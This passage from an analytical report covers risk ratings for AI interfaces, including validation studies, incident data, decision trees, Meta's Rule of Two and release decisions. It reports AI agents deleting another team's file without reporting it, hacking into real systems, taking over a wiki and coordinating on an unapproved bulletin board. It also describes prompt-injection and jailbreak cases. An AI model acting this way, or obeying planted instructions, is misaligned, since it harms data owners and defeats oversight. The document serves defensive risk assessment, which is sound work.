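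This is less damning than it looks, because the contributors' concerns and the example scores were based on very different harms. Contributors worried about goal manipulation because a misdirected agent could do irreversible harm to financial systems or safety-critical controls. In OWASP's example, the misdirected assistant has no tools and only gives inaccurate results, so its base score is 2.1. If the manipulation had done enough damage for a base score of 7.2, the same ten agent factors would have produced a score of 9.0 (Critical).

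For cascading failures, the difference seems to be about where to count the harm. Contributors' explanations suggest that they ranked a cascade lower because they saw it as the consequence of some earlier failure. The worked example instead starts with a message that passes through one agent and crashes others, and it counts all the downstream damage.

One example can't represent a whole category of risk, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the equation. A fairer check would score several examples of each risk, from trivial to disastrous, and have people rank the same examples without seeing the scores.

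Expert opinion is also an unreliable test of the scores. The order of OWASP's own list has a correlation of 0.75 with the AIVSS scores in the worked examples but only about 0.1 with the survey, so a reader could use the list to confirm AIVSS and the survey to reject it. Neither is independent, since the survey covered the project's contributors and OWASP wrote both the list and the examples.

The survey's averages were also close together. The gap between the highest and lowest was 31% of the possible range, which would be less than three places on a ranking from first to tenth. OWASP takes this as a sign that the ten risks are tightly connected, but disagreement among respondents would also produce close averages, because high and low ranks for the same risk average out towards the middle.

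### Votes and incident records

OWASP has gone further in a separate project, its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the new edition in August. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, hundreds of practitioners voted on earlier editions, and judgement alone determined the ranking. This time, the project checked the vote against records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers sorted the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that there was enough data to influence the ranking.

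The practitioners' vote didn't always match the incident records. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote for the third year running despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be overestimating the danger, or the records may undercount it, since a company that finds its customer list on the Internet may log a data leak without tracing it to an instruction hidden in a delivery note.

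According to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter quoted in the announcement by OWASP (2026), the vote and the records agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Excessive agency, now ranked third, means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. His assessment offers some support for including tools and autonomy in an interface score.

The support is limited because incident counts aren't adjusted for how much agents are used. Excessive agency could be rising up the list because agents are getting more dangerous or because more people use them. Entries in vulnerability databases also typically describe a weakness someone found, whether or not it hurt anyone.

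### A matched test of four interfaces

A controlled test can measure rates directly. It would give the same model the same jobs through all four interfaces and compare the amount of harm with the scores. For the shop's request to delete old customers, the set-up might look like this:

| Interface | What the model receives | How its decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The request and a description of the customer table | A participant decides whether to run the suggested command |
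| Bare API | The same text, sent by a program | The program passes the reply to the database |
| Tool use | The same text, plus functions to search and delete | Software runs each call after a participant approves it |
| Autonomous code execution | The same text, plus an account on the machine | The agent runs its own code |

Each run would start with a fresh copy of the database. At the end, software would check the database against a list of customers who should have stayed, to find any who were missing. This would measure harm the same way on every interface, instead of judging chat by its words and agents by their tool calls.

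The jobs should include honest requests, malicious ones and ordinary ones with an instruction planted in the data. For the malicious requests, the tester should be free to add tools to the API, as a real attacker would. The researchers would also have to run everything twice, once with the same system prompt throughout to isolate the effect of the interface, and once with the products as shipped to measure what customers get.

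Simulated users would be cheaper than human participants but could distort the results. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. He also cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing would also avoid harms such as deleting the wrong customer, so the researchers should report how many jobs each interface completed alongside the harm.

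The number of runs needed depends on how rare the harm is. Researchers would need about 430 independent runs per interface to distinguish a harmful-action rate of 5% from one of 10%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% would take about 4,700. Repeating one job gives less information than running many different jobs, because repeats tend to have the same outcome.

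Four interfaces are also too few to validate a score. The AIVSS totals rank chat and the API as tied for safest, followed by tool use and then the agent. If the interface made no difference, the measured rates would still fit that ranking about one time in 12. A convincing study would cover several models and several products of each type. It should include pairs that differ in one factor, such as the same assistant with and without an approval step, and the researchers should fix the scores before anyone sees the results.

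Error rates alone could still be misleading because they leave out how much damage each error does. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes customer records in 6% of runs, 10 at a time, while the agent does so in 3% of runs, 400 at a time. The assistant makes the mistake twice as often, but it wrongly deletes an average of 0.6 records per run, compared with 12 for the agent. A risk score should reflect these averages.

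Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Gupta et al. and Rodríguez et al. gave matched requests to the same models in chat and with tools, but they covered only two of the four interfaces and didn't compare their results with a score.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is the largest recent set of public results, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. It presents results by model, benchmark and risk area but not by interface, so it doesn't fill the gap.

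The tracker includes both conversations and agents. In conversation, attackers who sought help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of single attempts. As an agent, the same model cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks. The lower figure doesn't show that the model is safer as an agent, because the two benchmarks cover different harms and only the first involves an attacker.

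The cheating benchmark is close to the shop's problem, though. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

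The ten AIVSS factors would not capture that gap because they leave out propensity. A single propensity figure for each model wouldn't be enough, because models rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the most resistant to prompt injection.

Even this benchmark's estimates for individual models are quite uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A matched study with a similar number of scenarios could easily miss a twofold difference between interfaces.

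### What incident counts can show

Harm in actual use would be the most convincing evidence, but it isn't yet available from public records. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. An outsider can use these to count cases by month and by type of misbehaviour, and to set a minimum for the total number.

An outsider can't work out a rate without knowing the number of runs. The 19 cases would be 19 per million if there were a million comparable runs, but about one in 50 million if there were a billion. The cluster in May and June could mean that a worse model was in use, that agents were doing more work, or that someone searched those months more carefully. The cases also don't cover chat.

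The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, as figures from Anthropic show. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model might have reached the Internet, a rate of about 21 per million. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training runs, and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about eight per billion, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate.

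Neither figure describes a product as shipped, because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships and had been told that they were in a simulation with no Internet access. The four cases may also be closer to one accident than to four, because the same outside partner built all four tests and a misconfiguration connected them to the Internet. Even if the cases were independent, four could occur by chance with a true average of anywhere from about one to ten.

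Deciding what counts as one incident is another problem. Faisal reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A database could record this activity as a single incident, as one incident per agent, or as one per message.

Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of a German wiki for many months before the public did. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked into other companies started from internal environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026), whereas an interface rating covers products that customers use.

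Safeguards also change, often because of an incident, so a rate from June may not apply to the same interface in December. Testing is even harder if providers act on the scores. They might give a high-scoring agent a better sandbox and closer monitoring, and it might then cause fewer incidents than a medium-scoring assistant that got less attention. The agent's score would look wrong because the provider had acted on it. CVSS has a similar problem, since companies that patch high-scoring flaws first leave attackers fewer chances to exploit them.

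### Comparing incidents with ordinary runs

A provider could avoid some of these problems with a case-control study, which doesn't require a count of every run. Allodi and Massacci used this method for software flaws. The provider would collect its incidents, draw a random sample of ordinary runs from the same months and model, and compare the factor levels of the two groups.

Suppose 18 of a provider's 20 incidents happened with no approval step, and 100 of 200 sampled ordinary runs had no approval step. The odds of having no approval step are 18 to 2 among the incidents and 100 to 100 among the ordinary runs, so the odds ratio is 9. If incidents are rare, runs without an approval step were about nine times as likely to end in an incident. The provider could compare total scores the same way to see whether incidents come disproportionately from the highest-scoring interfaces.

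OpenAI's 19 published cases provide one part of the data for such a study. The other part is its ordinary runs, which only OpenAI can access. To compare all four interfaces, the provider would also have to search each one equally thoroughly for incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely and seldom checks its chat logs would find more incidents among the agents even if the true rates were equal.

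## Using the ratings to decide what to release

A provider has to decide which interfaces to release long before it has enough incident data to validate a score. CVSS is a cautionary example because many organisations turned its base score into a rule, against FIRST's advice.

### How a severity score became a rule

The online shop takes card payments, so it has to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. For external scans, the standard requires businesses to resolve every flaw scored 4.0 or higher, according to a passage quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*. The scanning company Qualys treats a base score of 4.0 or more as an automatic failure, with a few exceptions, according to its *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*. Qualys takes its scores from the US government's database and assigns its own to flaws that have no entry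 in the public catalogue.

If the password leak in curl had been the shop's only problem, a scan would have failed the shop under CISA's original score of 9.1 and passed it a few days later under the corrected score of 3.4, although nothing on the shop's computers had changed.

The US government made similar rules. From 2019, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws on systems connected to the Internet and 30 days to fix High ones. *Risk Based Prioritization* also records that FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, required the base score as a flaw's "original risk rating". To comply with FedRAMP, the software company GitLab proposed moving High findings from its second priority level to its first in *Update Vulnerability management process for FedRAMP SLAs*.

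Rule-makers had reasons to choose the base score. It is public, it exists for most known flaws, and an auditor can check it without knowing anything about the company's systems. An environmental score is usually closer to the real risk, but the company under audit supplies the facts behind it and benefits from a lower score.

Version 4.0 of CVSS responded with four names that show which information a score includes, as FIRST sets out in its list of changes:

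| Name | Information included | Who usually has the added information |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS-B | The flaw's own properties | The software's maker |
| CVSS-BT | The same, plus threats | Companies that track attacks |
| CVSS-BE | The same as CVSS-B, plus the local environment | The customer |
| CVSS-BTE | All of these | All three together |

Names such as CVSS-B are necessary because the number alone doesn't show which factors the scorer filled in. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the calculator always uses all three groups of factors and fills in default values for any that the scorer leaves out. But an auditor can still apply a threshold to a CVSS-B score, despite its label.

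According to Tevora's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Vulnerability Scanning*, CVSS is now optional for internal scans but still required for external ones. Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes security briefings, reports that the US federal government has formally replaced CVSS severity with a model that puts flaws under active attack first.

### If an interface score triggered legal duties

Suppose a law required an outside audit of any interface with an AIVSS factor total of 8 or more. The unattended agent, with a total of 8.5, would need one. Its provider could ship it with approval switched on, which would lower autonomy from 1 to 0 and the total to 7.5. The agent would no longer need an audit, even if owners could switch approval off with one click. The provider could also stop selling the agent and publish sample code for building one on the API, which has a total of 2.0.

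Both tricks depend on rating a product by its default settings or its name. A rule that covers any configuration the provider supports or documents could prevent both.

If the law used the final AIVSS score instead, the provider would have a reason to claim "strong" mitigation, because that rating keeps any finding below High. Such claims can be hard to check even when the provider and the tester cooperate. UK AISI spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from verifying the final set-up. OpenAI's other outside testers found that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had confirmed. A scorer could rate the mitigation "strong" based on those tests, or "partial" because UK AISI couldn't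 verify the final set-up.

The provider benefits from a low score. A company that sells protection for AI agents benefits from a high one, and so may a researcher whose reward depends on the severity of a finding. Two independent scorers with no stake in the result would help, but they would need funding and access to the product.

A duty based on measured harm would also give providers a reason to test less, because they would find fewer failures. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat a missing test as a poor result. Even then, the provider could choose easy tests, so an outside body should choose at least some of them.

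### Replacing the number with a decision tree

The main alternative to CVSS for setting priorities is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring and colleagues, the critics of the CVSS formula, proposed it in 2019. An SSVC user answers a short series of multiple-choice questions and follows a decision tree to an action.

CISA's version has four questions. They cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how badly it would harm essential services and public well-being. The possible results are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible with senior managers involved.

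"Stakeholder-specific" means that different parties use different trees. A software maker decides whether to write a patch, while its customers decide when to install it. Likewise, an AI provider decides whether to release an agent, and the shop decides whether to connect it to the customer table.

Until OWASP finishes its SSVC companion to AIVSS, a provider could start from a small tree like this one, which covers accidents and planted instructions:

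| Can it do something nobody can undo? | Does a person approve that first? | Can it reach private data or sensitive systems? | Does it read text from strangers? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Skip | Skip | Skip | Release |
| Yes | Yes | Skip | Skip | Release with approval locked on |
| Yes | No | No | Skip | Release in a sandbox only |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Limited trial with backups |
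| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hold |

The four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and these five rows cover all of them. Sending private data to an outsider counts as irreversible, so a nightly backup alone wouldn't move the shop's agent to the first row. The agent would also have to be unable to send out the customer list.

A chat window with no connections reaches "Release" after one question. The tool-using assistant can delete customer records but needs approval, so the provider can release it if users can't turn approval off. The unattended agent working on the live table reaches "Hold". Its provider can change that result by requiring approval, removing the agent's access to sensitive systems or blocking text from strangers.

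The bare API returns only text, so the tree gives "Release" for the interface as offered. A developer who connects it to tools would have to answer the questions again for the new product.

With a decision tree, nobody has to choose whether a middle level counts as 0.5 or 0.8, and nine low-risk factors can't cancel out one dangerous one. The tree also makes the reason for a decision easy to see. But its order and actions are still judgements, and someone more worried about privacy than deletion might arrange them differently.

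The tree doesn't guarantee agreement either. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's AI scorers matched official SSVC answers far less often than they matched official CVSS vectors. A yes-or-no question can also hide large differences in quality. For example, an owner who reads every deletion request carefully and one who clicks "approve" without looking both count as "yes".

The tree also leaves out deliberate misuse. A provider following it would release a chat product built on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the chat window takes no action. Before using the tree, the provider has to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and the filters and account checks that limit access to them.

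### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for one of the same hazards, prompt injection. Meta considers prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models, so it tries to limit the damage from a successful attack. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse these attacks, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
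- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

In Meta's main example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect its owner's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one blocks it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

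The next table compares the rule with the tree for several versions of the shop's product.

| Product | Properties | Rule of Two | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that needs approval to delete | A, B, C | Allowed with supervision | Release with approval locked on |
| Unattended agent on live data | A, B, C | Not allowed | Hold |
| Unattended agent on live data that reads only staff files | B, C | Allowed | Limited trial with backups |
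| Unattended agent that browses the web without private data | A, C | Allowed | Release in a sandbox only |

The Rule of Two and the tree differ most on the agent that reads only staff files. Nobody outside the shop can plant an instruction, so the Rule of Two lets the agent run unattended. Meta gives a similar example of an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only filtered sources. But the shop's agent could misunderstand an honest request and delete the wrong customers' records. The tree is stricter because it also has to cover such accidents. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

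The Rule of Two is more precise than the tree about when an agent has each ability. It applies to a session, and Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opened internal systems. The tree would treat this agent as having all its abilities at once unless the assessor rated the two phases separately.

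Sessions are a less reliable boundary when an assistant keeps memory between them. Suppose that in a session without access to private data, the shop's assistant reads a planted instruction and saves it in its notes. If it opens those notes the next day with access to the customer table, the untrustworthy input has reached a session with private data. Developers who rely on the rule should treat saved notes as untrustworthy if strangers could have influenced them.

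Both methods depend heavily on approval. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. It plans to research whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

### Real release decisions

OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in ChatGPT in February 2025. Its first system card appeared to give a clear example of a release decision that depended on the interface. OpenAI wrote in the card that, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion risk, "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", as quoted in All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*.

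OpenAI soon withdrew that explanation. According to a correction in TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company said it had worded the card incorrectly and that its persuasion research was separate from the API decision. The model stayed out of the API for a time, but that is poor evidence that persuasion risk was the reason.

The current version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the model Medium for persuasion. OpenAI argues that the model is poorly suited to mass persuasion because it is slow and expensive and has low rate limits. Rate limits belong to the interface, and a provider could set different ones for an API, yet the card gives the whole model one persuasion rating. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium, so the rating alone can't explain why OpenAI released the model in ChatGPT before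 the API.

The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that developers later got access, with web search, code execution and support for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data). The API version could therefore reach any tools or data a developer connected to it.

OpenAI again staggered access by interface when it released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, on 23 April 2026. It delayed API access because "API deployments require different safeguards". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the API opened the next day, with an updated system card describing the additional safeguards.

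The AIVSS factors suggest the opposite order. Codex writes and runs code, so it would have a much higher factor total than a bare API. But OpenAI has a direct relationship with people who use Codex, whereas one API customer may serve thousands of people whom OpenAI can't tell apart unless the customer identifies them. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the customer's whole product. It also sets enforcement thresholds that vary by product. For misuse, knowing who is behind a request may matter more than whether the provider or the customer supplies the tools.

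The separation was also incomplete. Useful Machines reports that developers with a Codex subscription could use GPT-5.5 from their own tools before the API opened. Anyone rating Codex as extended would have had to include those tools.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it divided access by user and hazard. Fable 5 was available through both the API and subscriptions from the first day, with its safeguards on. Approved cyberdefenders could use the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. The same weights would then have three levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this division, with organisations applying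 for Mythos through verification programmes.

Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their June launch, after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. A new safeguard made it possible to release them again on about 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this safeguard, a classifier in Fable 5, blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases.

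Governments can influence the decision too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

These decisions depended on different combinations of interface, users and safeguards. Four rows for chat, API, tool use and autonomous code execution would not show the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A provider needs another row whenever a group of users gets different safeguards.

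### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Providers that sign this chapter have to consider a model's capabilities along with other possible sources of risk, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the provider releases it and the number of users. Tests have to match the model's expected use, including equivalent tools and surrounding software. A provider that plans to sell an agent therefore can't rely on tests of the model in a chat window.

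The Code requires providers to define tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and allows them to add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. It doesn't require a separate rating for each interface. The closest requirement is that providers' reports to the EU's AI Office describe the versions of the model on offer and how their safeguards and risks differ. A table with one row per interface would be a sensible way to present this, but providers could also use prose.

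### A record for one model

A provider could combine these methods in a short record. The first part, which would apply to every interface, would give the date, the exact model version and what attackers could already do without the model. It would also report how much the model can contribute to each serious hazard, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, when testers give it good tools and remove the safeguards.

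The second part would have a row for each interface. All the results in the example below are invented. The vector records the answers to the tree's questions: irreversible action (IR), approval (AP), sensitive data or systems (SD) and untrusted text (UT). Y means yes, N means no, and X means that the question doesn't apply or the answer depends on the customer.

| Interface | Vector | Measured rates | Safeguards | Action | Date |
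|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | `IR:N/AP:X/SD:N/UT:N` | Harmful advice in 14 of 1,000 honest jobs | Filters, accounts, system prompt | Release | 2 Nov 2026 |
| Bare API | `IR:N/AP:X/SD:X/UT:X` | Harmful advice in 17 of 1,000 honest jobs | Filters, access keys | Release; customers who add tools rate their own product | 2 Nov 2026 |
| API with an attacker's tools | `IR:Y/AP:N/SD:X/UT:X` | Completed 3 of 200 malicious jobs | Filters, account review | Verified accounts only | 2 Nov 2026 |
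| Tool use | `IR:Y/AP:Y/SD:Y/UT:Y` | Wrong deletion in 6 of 1,000 honest jobs; obeyed 4 of 1,000 planted instructions | Approval, short list of functions | Release with approval locked on | 2 Nov 2026 |
| Autonomous code execution | `IR:Y/AP:N/SD:Y/UT:Y` | Wrong deletion in 9 of 1,000 honest jobs; obeyed 22 of 1,000 planted instructions | Automated monitor | Hold | 16 Nov 2026 |

The agent has a later date because its provider replaced the monitor and tested it again. The row for an attacker's tools covers misuse, so its action comes from the capability assessment and the safeguard test, not from the tree. A provider that uses AIVSS could add the ten factor levels to each vector.

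The safeguards column should link to a list of the accounts the interface can use and the actions it may take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take. The shop's agent might need a login that can delete rows, but be allowed to delete them only for customers with no open orders.

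The table should include the number of runs behind each measured rate, because "0%" alone hides how high the true rate could be. If testers see no harmful actions in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The record should also explain differences that the interface didn't cause. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* gives the same model's results on hacking exercises with and without web browsing. The table shows how many exercises the model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

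| Difficulty | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| College | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

OpenAI found that the model, when it could browse, had often looked up hints or complete solutions to these published exercises. When OpenAI excluded those runs, the success rate for a single attempt at the college exercises fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the remaining differences between browsing and no browsing were within the margin of error. A record that gave only the figures in the table would greatly overstate how much browsing helps the model hack a new target, whose solution isn't online.

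### Changes that force a new rating

A rating applies only to the product that the provider tested. These changes should trigger a new one:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider retrains the weights | The capability assessment and every row |
| New tool or connection | The assistant can now send email | The vector and tests for that interface |
| Lasting memory | The assistant keeps notes between sessions | Tests in which an instruction planted in one session could take effect in another |
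| Wider permissions | A read-only login can now delete rows | The vector, and tests of accidents and planted instructions |
| Less supervision | Users can switch off approval | The vector and all tests for that interface |
| Changed safeguard or system prompt | The provider replaces a filter | Tests on every interface that uses it |
| Wider access | A trial for vetted partners opens to the public | The misuse assessment |
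| Serious incident or new attack | A jailbreak becomes public | Tests of that attack on every interface |

Changes to tools are easy to overlook because the product may keep its name. In February 2025, the code tool in OpenAI's deep research had no Internet access, and deep research couldn't visit arbitrary web addresses, which made it harder for an attacker to extract a user's data with a planted instruction. In July, OpenAI gave deep research users a visual browser through a new product, ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers that browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to services such as Google Drive.

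According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), users have been able to connect deep research to any app or MCP server since February 2026. They can also restrict its searches to trusted sites. Connecting an app may expose private data or let the model make changes, while restricting searches means the model reads less text from strangers. Two users of deep research could therefore need different ratings.

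Not every change justifies weeks of testing, so a provider could run the same set of a few hundred jobs after each small update and repeat the full assessment if the results got noticeably worse. The set would need new jobs from time to time, because developers may gradually tune the product to pass the old ones.

Ratings should also expire, since attackers improve even when a product stays the same. The EU's Code requires providers to update their reports when new tools or uses undermine the case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Six months would be a reasonable maximum for an interface rating too, although an agent that gets new tools every few weeks will usually need a new rating much sooner.
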